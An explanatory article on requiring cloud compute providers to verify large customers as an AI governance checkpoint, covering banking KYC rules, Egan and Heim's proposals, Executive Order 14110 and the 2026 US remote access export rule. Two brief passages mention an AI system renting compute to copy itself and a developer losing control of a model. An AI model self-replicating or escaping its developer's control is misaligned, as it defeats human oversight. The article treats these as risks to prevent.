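# Customer verification at cloud compute providers as a checkpoint for AI governance

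## What customer verification at compute providers means

Customer verification at compute providers is an AI governance proposal that would require firms that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must when they open an account. It is also known by the banking term know-your-customer, or KYC. Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent those chips instead of buying them, so providers are in a position to check who these developers are. Stronger versions of the proposal would also have providers report a customer's identity to a government or refuse service.

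### Compute, and how developers get it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The total compute a job uses is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications inside a model. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second, so multiplying the speed at which the chips run by the running time gives the total. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A cloud firm bills by the chip-hour, so it already has most of the figures in this calculation, though it may have to estimate how busy the chips were.

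Training produces a model. The chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a finished model with a smaller, more specific body of data, usually for a small fraction of the original compute. Inference is running the model to answer requests. One answer takes little compute, but a service with millions of users can occupy as many chips as a training run. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that training and inference leave different traces in a data center, since a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data from local storage.

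A developer can build its own data center and fill it with its own chips, in which case the chip seller is probably the outsider who knows most about it. It can lease a building with power and cooling and install its own chips there. The landlord then knows who the tenant is and how large the electricity bill is, but does not run the machines. It can reserve a cluster, a fixed block of someone else's chips, for months or years, usually after lawyers on both sides negotiate a contract. Or it can rent chips on demand, by the hour, through an account that may require little more than an email address and a payment card.

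The last two arrangements are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processors, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. US export lawyers call much the same thing "remote access", which the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, names Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the typical companies renting it out. A compute provider is a firm that gives others access to data-center computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the term mostly for cloud firms, but leaves open whether large technology companies should keep similar records on their own in-house use.

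### The banking model

Proposals for customer verification at compute providers borrow most of their vocabulary from banking. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, is in charge of the bank rules. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core duties: verifying the customer, verifying the people behind a corporate customer, understanding the purpose of the relationship, and continuing to monitor it.

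Customer verification starts with identification. The US federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. Within a reasonable time, the bank must check these against documents, such as a passport or articles of incorporation, or against outside sources, such as public databases. It must also check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. The bank needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is a lower standard than certainty.

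Because a company with perfect papers can still be a front, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define these as every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25 percent or more of the equity, plus one person who runs the company, so between one and five people. In FinCEN's worked example, a woman who owns 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another is a beneficial owner because her stakes total 36⅔ percent, while two people with 16⅔ percent each are not.

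The bank must verify the identities of the people named as owners, but it may rely on the customer's representative to name them instead of investigating ownership itself, unless it knows facts that cast doubt on that information. Naming a stand-in breaks the rule, but a bank with no reason for suspicion may never find out. Since February 2026 a bank may check owners when a company first becomes a customer, and afterwards only when doubts arise or its own risk procedures call for it, instead of at every new account. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making that relief a permanent part of the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

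The depth of the checks depends on risk. The FDIC (2024), a federal bank supervisor, told banks that no type of customer automatically calls for extra steps and that their effort should match the risk of the particular relationship. When that risk is high, banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means deeper checks, for instance on where the customer's money comes from. *Recommendation 19* of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires banks to apply enhanced measures, in proportion to the risk, to customers from countries that FATF has singled out.

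Once the account is open, the bank learns what the customer normally does and watches for departures from it. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money is criminal or that the customer is evading the rules. The bank must also file if the transaction is unusual for the customer and it can find no reasonable explanation. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

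### Verification is one duty among several

Banks run all this as a single compliance programme, and people outside banking tend to call the whole of it "KYC". Regulators treat the parts separately. FinCEN and other agencies have warned banks in guidance that identifying customers does not by itself satisfy the duty to report suspicious activity. The distinction matters more for compute, because no law has yet combined the parts in the same way and each proposal includes a different selection of them.

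Suppose a new corporate customer asks a cloud provider for 8,000 chips for three months. To verify the customer, the provider establishes that the company exists, who runs it and who owns it. Egan and Heim suggest collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors, along with each owner's nationality, home address and government identification number, and checking these against official registries. The provider then knows who the customer is, but not what the chips are for, and it supplies them without telling any government.

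Monitoring use concerns what happens on the chips afterwards. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment on US export controls, Heim and Egan observe that ordinary billing already shows providers how much compute each customer uses, but that identifying the end user requires a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. A customer can state its purpose, but they concede that a provider will struggle to confirm it, because training and inference both use a lot of compute and some providers sell "confidential" computing that prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Heim and Egan suggest using indirect signs instead, such as chip-hours and how the chips connect to each other.

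Reporting means sending information to a government. The cloud firm in the example could verify the company, keep the records and disclose nothing until a court or an agency asked. Egan and Heim propose that the provider also report customers that fit a high-risk profile written by the government. The profile might include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than current cutting-edge models need.

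Under licensing, a public authority decides whether a transaction may go ahead, as in the US Commerce Department's remote access rule of November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, the export rules' measure of combined chip power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The department expects the supplier to hold records of how the data center checks its customers, which serve as evidence. If the data center will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that before it ships.

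A provider can refuse service without performing any of the other duties. For example, it can block all of a country's internet addresses without identifying any customers. It can also verify a customer thoroughly and then serve it. Banking rules link verification to refusal when verification fails. Under FATF's *Recommendation 10*, a bank that cannot complete its checks must decline the account or end the relationship, and should consider filing a report. This covers customers the bank cannot identify. Refusing a customer because of who it is requires a separate list or rule specifying whom to refuse.

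Much of the disagreement over KYC for compute arises because people have different measures from this list in mind. Surveillance concerns apply mainly to monitoring and reporting, while the power to stop a customer comes from licensing and refusal. Verification alone is not very intrusive, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to give their real name. Some writers also use "KYC" for checks that AI companies run on people using their finished models, rather than checks on customers renting chips to build models. BlueDot Impact treats the checks on model users as a separate proposal.

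### The argument as a chain of premises

Set out step by step, the case for placing a check at the compute provider needs seven claims.

1. The most dangerous capabilities appear first in models that take a great deal of compute. The main support is the scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows. Heim and colleagues put the growth in compute behind leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years. They also supply an awkward case: AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. The word "first" matters, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

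2. That compute passes through few providers. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, Amazon and Oracle in 2023 as examples of firms with the most advanced capacity. Heim and colleagues find the provider market significantly concentrated too, though less strikingly than chip design or manufacture.

3. The actors of concern rent it. Egan and Heim argue that the amounts involved make it impractical for most developers to run their own data centers. "Most" is a weak word to rest on here, because the exceptions are likely to be the richest companies and states, and they need never meet a provider.

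4. Providers can establish who these customers are. Companies already keep such information ready for their banks, so collecting it should be easy. Shell companies are the obvious trouble. In 2023 Egan and Heim could point to a coming federal requirement that companies registered in the US report who controls them. FinCEN permanently ended that duty for US companies in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what US persons had already filed, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026) recounts.

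5. Volume separates the few customers worth checking from the many who are not. Chip-hours convert into operations, so a provider can apply a compute threshold without reading anyone's code. The threshold fails against structuring, the banking term for splitting an activity into pieces that each stay below the line, unless somebody adds the pieces up.

6. Knowing who they are lets somebody do something useful. A name is worth having if there is a rule to enforce against its owner, or at least a question to put to them. Cloud access has a real advantage at this step, which Egan and Heim stress: nobody can recall a chip after export, but a provider can cut off a customer at any time.

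7. The provider is the right party to bear the duty, at a tolerable cost in money and privacy. The precedent is not cheap. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for what US financial institutions spent on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expect a far smaller bill for compute because so few customers would cross the threshold. On privacy, Heim and colleagues think checks on direct buyers of very large amounts would burden consumers hardly at all, yet they warn that central control over compute gives regulators, governments and companies an opening for abuse.

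The case requires all seven claims to be true, and the probability of that cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim. If each claim independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true would be about 48 percent (0.9^7).

That calculation is too harsh in one respect, because several of the premises can be partly true. If half the actors of concern rent their compute, a scheme can still reach that half, which may be worth the trouble unless the dangerous ones are all in the other half. Which premises matter most also depends on the purpose. A government that wants to keep particular foreign companies off American chips depends heavily on providers seeing through shell companies, but it doesn't need as close a link between compute and danger. Early warning of dangerous capabilities does require a close link, but the government gets most of what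 it needs when an honest developer gives its real name.

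## How the proposals and rules developed, 2023 to 2026

Early proposals for checking large cloud customers were mainly meant to identify who was building the most capable AI models. By the end of 2026, the United States had a rule that relied on such checks, but its purpose was to keep companies from China and about twenty other countries from using large numbers of advanced American chips. People were already discussing both purposes in 2023, and governments have so far acted mostly to restrict access to chips.

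### The first proposals

In May 2023 Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that borrowed the know-your-customer principle from banking. It applied the principle to the cloud on which a powerful model runs, the customers who use the model and the content it generates, a much broader scope than chip rental. Egan and Heim cite Brad Smith, the company's president, as an early advocate of using such techniques to make AI development more accountable. As one of the largest compute providers, Microsoft would have had to carry out some of these checks itself. Its support is therefore some evidence that providers would find them tolerable, though a company of its size can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can.

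In a response to the UK's Future of Compute Review, Jess Whittlestone and co-authors called the review a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance. Egan and Heim cite that response to support the point that a government needs to find the organisations using the most training compute and talk to them about risk.

Policymakers in Washington, meanwhile, were worried about China. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips through the cloud. In July 2023, Representative Jackson introduced a bill that would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau.

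In October 2023, Egan and Heim published a proposal that tried to serve both purposes with one scheme. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because they thought American firms would lose business while Chinese developers built up their own chip industry or found a provider elsewhere. They preferred to let those customers keep renting while being monitored, from a provider that could cut off their access.

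Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to customers based on how much compute they used, regardless of their country. The government would set a threshold in total operations, high enough to exempt most developers, and would revise it with industry as training became more efficient. Providers would have to cooperate to catch customers evading the threshold. Sharing customer information with rivals can raise antitrust problems, so Egan and Heim also wanted the government to publish guidance on that. The Commerce Department would need staff able to design and enforce the scheme. Other countries would need to adopt similar standards, because otherwise the US might lose customers and its ability to see what they were doing.

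Egan and Heim also suggested changing the export rules to bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. They expected the same records to help with domestic safety, because if Congress later regulated models above some compute threshold, the provider would be well placed to notice when a developer crossed it. In a footnote, they added that a provider that served only legitimate legal entities might stop an AI system from renting compute to copy itself.

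### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its plan for cloud providers applied only to their foreign customers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers would run a customer identification programme for these customers and report to the government when one of them trained a highly capable model.

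The Commerce Department published a draft regulation to this effect in January 2024. It would have required providers to identify every foreign customer of any IaaS product, even someone renting one cheap server for a website. Only the duty to report training depended on the size of the job. The identity check was this broad because, in addition to Biden's order, the regulation carried out one that President Trump had signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers who attack from rented American servers.

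Egan and Heim proposed checking only large customers, including American ones. Commerce proposed identifying foreign customers, even small ones, and exempting Americans. That approach makes sense for catching hackers abroad, but it is poorly suited to early warning about dangerous models, because several of the leading developers were American. In practice, Americans would not have been fully exempt, since providers would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones were foreign.

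In March 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and verify domestic customers whose use reached frontier levels. Their main reason was that the government otherwise had to trust developers to report their own large training runs, as required. A provider's records could show whether a developer had failed to report one. They expected the added checks to affect only customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

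Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper also went further than Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal. It covered deploying models as well as developing them, while the 2023 proposal left large-scale inference for later. Egan and Heim had only raised the possibility that technology companies should keep records of their in-house compute. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They also asked providers to do much more than check a name against a register, giving them four roles: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, enforcing rules against them.

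None of this took effect. Commerce had not issued a final regulation when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on foreign training runs. It left the 2021 order in place, so the identity check still had some legal basis, but Commerce appears never to have finished that part either. The extension to domestic developers was meant to add to a federal scheme that no longer existed.

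### The turn to export control

Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had published a far more ambitious measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the internal numbers that training produces) of certain closed AI models. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that treated countries differently by tier. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would in exchange get access to the best American models and to the large chip clusters needed to train them.

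Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue it, and until then the Diffusion Rule remained unenforced in the regulations.

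Chinese companies could meanwhile rent advanced chips abroad. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS had not expressly said whether this rule covered a data center in, say, Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company. Many in the industry assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips were probably smuggled to China, but renting gave Chinese companies much the same computing power under an apparently lawful contract.

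One response was the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control statute to remote access through cloud services. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pressed for the bill and it had some support in both parties, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026. That Congress had only weeks left, and any bill it did not pass would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began to write customer checks into export licences. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. One condition was that the recipient itself run know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

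### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS announced the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, meaning the agency puts it into force first and takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

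The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order requires it. BIS wants to keep certain foreign companies, called "restricted companies" below, from training or running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others in the group.

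An exporter needs a licence once it knows that a data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of combined chip power, which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Only the chips that restricted companies can use count toward the threshold, so a site with 50,000 chips stays below it if those companies can use only 200. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export, as a low-volume order, more than twice as much chip power without a licence. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so crossing the threshold does not automatically mean a ban.

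**Linked sites.** When applying the threshold, BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites whose networks let them share work and resources as a single whole. If an operator in Norway rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the company has access to about 16 million units and the exporter needs a licence. If the sites weren't linked, the rentals would apparently stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

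**Service "to or for" a restricted company.** The licence requirement also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies it when a Singaporean firm rents the chips and either uses them to train a model for a Chinese company or merely supplies models to one. The data center may have correctly verified the Singaporean firm's identity without knowing whom that firm works for. To comply, someone has to learn about the customer's customers, which goes considerably beyond Egan and Heim's basic identity check.

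The exporter's records of the data center's customer checks must cover whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. Holland & Knight think this wording extends the idea of an ultimate parent beyond ownership to include control. An exporter that ships without resolving gaps in this information is presumed to have known about the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability, so even without that presumption an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. If no licence is needed at the time of sale, the exporter must still warn the recipient that one will be needed if the recipient later serves restricted companies above the threshold.

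These duties give data center operators abroad a strong reason to know their customers even if their own governments don't require it, since they may not get more chips otherwise. The threat works only while operators want American technology, as most large ones do for now.

A data center that bought its chips for European customers and later offers them to a Chinese customer must get a licence before it passes the threshold. This requirement applies to whoever holds the hardware, including operators that took no part in importing it and American companies running data centers abroad. It also applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS has ruled out the exemption that export rules often give foreign products with a small share of American content.

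A data center that was already providing significant compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale assumes it means the 12 million threshold.

No licence is necessary when the data center provides the compute only for "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as in an online shop or a social media feed. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The definition excludes anything that generates new content. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes to customers, but it loses the exemption if it uses some of them to run a chatbot. Because the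 same chips can do both jobs, the data center has to know how the retailer is using them as well as verify its identity.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight list a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception only for deals among preapproved parties.

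The remote access control appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. The licence requirement applies to exporting chips and to transferring them within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is using chips that were never exported. Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered American providers with foreign customers. The rule now in force deals with a different set of providers, so it does not replace that proposal.

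### The dispute over legal authority

For years BIS had told cloud firms that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The chips stay where they are, and the customer gets only the results of the computation.

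In the new rule, BIS tries to regulate cloud services through its controls on chips. An exporter needs a licence to ship a chip if it knows the chip will go to a forbidden use, which now includes renting to restricted companies above the threshold. If the use changes later, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chip, even though the chip has not moved. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" because restricted companies already need a licence to obtain the chips.

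WilmerHale doubts that the statute authorizes every part of the rule. It reads the rule as regulating a service that companies outside the United States provide, and notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant that power. BIS didn't get the power from Congress and acted anyway, which is awkward for the agency. But its support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the authority, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to settle doubts about a power they already have.

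The objection seems weakest for new shipments, where an exporter is sending a physical product abroad and BIS is asking what the product is for. It is much stronger for a data center that bought its chips lawfully years ago and still serves the same Chinese customer, because nothing crosses a border and the use does not change. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift.

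In the text accompanying the rule, BIS also claims that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always covered more than direct deliveries. On this reading, an exporter already needed a licence if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data center's compute. National Law Review openly mocks this as the announcement of a ban that nobody had noticed for three years.

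Even if BIS is right about 2023, the new rule covers cases that the older control does not. The older control depends on a customer's share of a data center, while the new rule depends on how much computing power the customer rents. If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the company is not the majority user under the older control, but the chips it rents exceed the new threshold of 12 million units. If a small data center rents all of its 600 H100s to the same company, the total stays below that threshold, but BIS would say that the data center's supplier has needed a licence since 2023.

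BIS advises companies that violated the older control to disclose the violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A supplier that relied on the 2009 opinion now has to decide whether to report itself for sales it believed were lawful at the time.

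## Why the cloud provider rather than the chip seller, the developer or the model API

The remote access rule puts its licence requirement on whoever ships or holds advanced chips. New York and Illinois have passed laws that put safety duties on the companies that train models. A government could also require checks on people who use finished models through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. A duty on compute providers is worth adding only if it catches something that these other checks miss.

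### Why compute can be governed at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute. It argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to regulate than the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs.

**Compute is detectable.** The chips in a frontier training run use a lot of electricity. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. The data center can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. An operator might hide one underground, though Sastry and colleagues know of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A bigger limitation is that satellite images don't show who is using a data center or for what, and most data centers also run work unrelated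 to AI.

Computing power is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two customers can't use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

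**Compute is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections to each other. Nobody has a comparable measure of research talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government may control where people work.

The supply of AI chips is concentrated. NVIDIA had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Cloud computing is also concentrated, but less than the chip supply.

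Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they don't give data, algorithms or talent that rating on any of them. The ratings are their own judgments, but the contrast between a physical chip and a file that anyone can copy seems right.

These properties show why a government might want to regulate compute, but only two of them give it much reason to do so through the cloud provider. The provider controls who can use the chips, and it already measures how much each customer uses. Concentration is a better argument for regulating the chip seller, and detectability doesn't favour the provider much because outsiders can see large data centers for themselves.

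### The four checkpoints compared

| | Chip seller | Compute provider | Developer | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | One dominant designer, plus resellers | A handful of large firms, plus smaller ones | Tens of organisations at the frontier | Each company that sells access to a model |
| What it knows | Buyer, quantity, first destination | Customer, amount of compute, type of cluster | Purpose, data, test results | Users and their requests |
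| When it learns this | At the sale, perhaps years before training | Usually when the customer signs a contract | While planning the model | After the model exists |
| Power to withdraw access | None after delivery | At any time | Depends on the developer obeying an order | At any time, but only over its own users |
| Whom it misses | Renters and buyers of resold chips | Companies that own their chips | Developers that don't report | The developer itself and anyone with a copy of the model |

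One of the most common arguments for the proposal is that there are few providers. Shortly before Executive Order 14110, the technology blog Interconnected contrasted the more than 4,000 American banks with the few cloud firms that mattered for AI, which it listed as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. It left out Chinese clouds because US regulators have no power over them. The list is too short for the remote access rule, which also concerns data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries.

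Cloud providers and frontier developers are both few in number, so the number of firms gives a regulator little reason to prefer providers. Providers' advantage is that new developers have to come to them for compute, whereas a regulator that relies on developers alone has to find them or wait for them to come forward. Heim and colleagues point out that each provider typically serves several AI companies, which also simplifies a regulator's work.

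The chip seller has the most leverage before a sale and very little afterwards. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares selling a chip with renting out its computing power. A government can control which country a chip first goes to, but it has no direct control over later resale, and nobody can monitor or change how the buyer uses the chip. A buyer can also combine small, individually harmless purchases into a large cluster. With rented compute, the provider can recheck the customer throughout the rental.

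Heim and Egan note that a government that discovers illegal resale can still punish the people responsible, for instance with sanctions. They add that future chips might contain mechanisms that restrict who uses them and how, although this was still a research project when they wrote.

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips as another way to strengthen the check at the chip seller. Each chip would carry a unique physical identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. This would help track resale, but not rental. If a data center in Malaysia bought 10,000 chips and kept them, the registry would correctly list the data center as their holder, whether it rented them to a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese military contractor.

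The remote access rule has the same problem, so exporters are expected to hold records of the data center's customer checks. Even a rule imposed on the chip seller depends on customer verification at the provider, because the seller has no other good way to find out who is renting the chips.

A developer knows far more than a provider about what a model is for, what data went into it and how it performed in safety tests. Heim and colleagues concede that a provider currently can't verify the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. If regulators want to know whether a model is dangerous, they have to ask the developer. But the developer has an interest in giving a favorable answer, and Heim and colleagues think developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A regulator that wants training to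 stop also depends on the developer to stop it, although a large enough fine may persuade the developer to comply.

The company that runs a model's API can observe individual users, which no check on renting chips allows. If someone asks the model for help making a pathogen, the company may be able to see the request and close the account. Most people who misuse AI probably never rent a training cluster, so this check matters whether or not cloud providers verify their customers. But it begins only once the model exists, and it covers only the copies that the company runs.

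Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules on the use of finished models wouldn't be enough for the most severe risks. First, running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, especially if a developer publishes the model's weights or a hacker steals them. Second, a model may do harm out of proportion to how much it is used. A model that designs a dangerous virus for a single user could cause a disaster far from where it runs. A developer might also lose control of a model internally before any outsider has an account.

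Someone running a stolen model may well be using rented chips. The original developer can't cut off that copy, but the cloud provider can, once the copy is located. Sastry and colleagues compare this to illegal websites with anonymous operators, where the best available response is often to shut down the server.

### One company at each checkpoint

Suppose a company unknown to the industry raises a lot of money and decides to train a model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that peak, the company needs 30,000 chips for about 100 days. It has no revenue and plans to rent the chips, which would cost about $144 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

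The chip seller doesn't learn that the company has rented the chips. It sold them to a cloud provider a year earlier and has a record of the provider's name and the data center's address, but nobody has to tell it when a new tenant arrives. If the company bought 30,000 chips directly, the seller would certainly notice and could refuse the order. But it couldn't do anything about the chips after delivery, and if the company split the order among several resellers, each might see only part of it.

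The provider learns the company's name and the size of the job before training starts. Egan and Heim note that in many cases the contract specifies the total compute, so the provider can do the calculation above and verify the customer before providing any compute. Some customers instead buy more compute as they go, so Egan and Heim want providers to monitor use continuously and begin the checks as a customer approaches the threshold.

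This company would probably match Egan and Heim's high-risk profile if the source of its money were unclear. They suggest that a provider could require such a customer to explain its funding or lose access. Interconnected goes further and proposes that the provider automatically report any unknown new customer that suddenly starts using AI compute. That rule would need a minimum volume to be workable, because applied literally it would cover every student who rents a single chip.

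If the provider becomes suspicious on day 40, it can end the rental. The company would then have a partly trained model and would need to find 30,000 chips somewhere else. This could delay it for months. But a developer can normally save its progress and resume elsewhere, so the delay could be brief if another provider has the capacity and asks fewer questions. Withdrawing access is therefore much more effective when providers act together than when only one is careful.

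The developer is the company itself, so it knows everything from the beginning. Whether a government knows depends on what the law requires the company to disclose and whether the company complies. New York's new law would require it to disclose little at this stage.

The API check doesn't apply yet, because the company has no model to offer. Once it has one, it will probably run the API itself, so it would be responsible for checking its customers, and nobody would be using that check to examine the company.

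In this example, the provider is the only outsider that learns of the training run in advance and can also interrupt it. But the example favors the provider, because the company rents its computing power and gives its real name. If the company owned its data center, the chip seller would be the best-placed outsider. The case for providers depends heavily on how often the companies that matter rent.

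### What provider checks add when developers are already regulated

Governments already know who most of the leading developers are. If a cloud firm told US officials in 2026 that OpenAI was renting a huge number of chips, they would not be surprised. Developers also face a growing number of direct legal duties, so checking them again through their cloud providers may seem like a lot of paperwork for little new information.

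The objection was weaker in 2024, when Heim and colleagues complained that the main AI rules in the US and EU lacked practical ways to check compliance, such as random inspections. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly addresses that complaint. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), that total includes fine-tuning and other later training by the same developer, and the law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the developer is based.

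New York opened a registration portal for the largest developers on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), registered developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A cloud provider could not supply this information from its billing records. These disclosures also partly address Sastry and colleagues' worry about models that cause harm before anyone outside the company has access.

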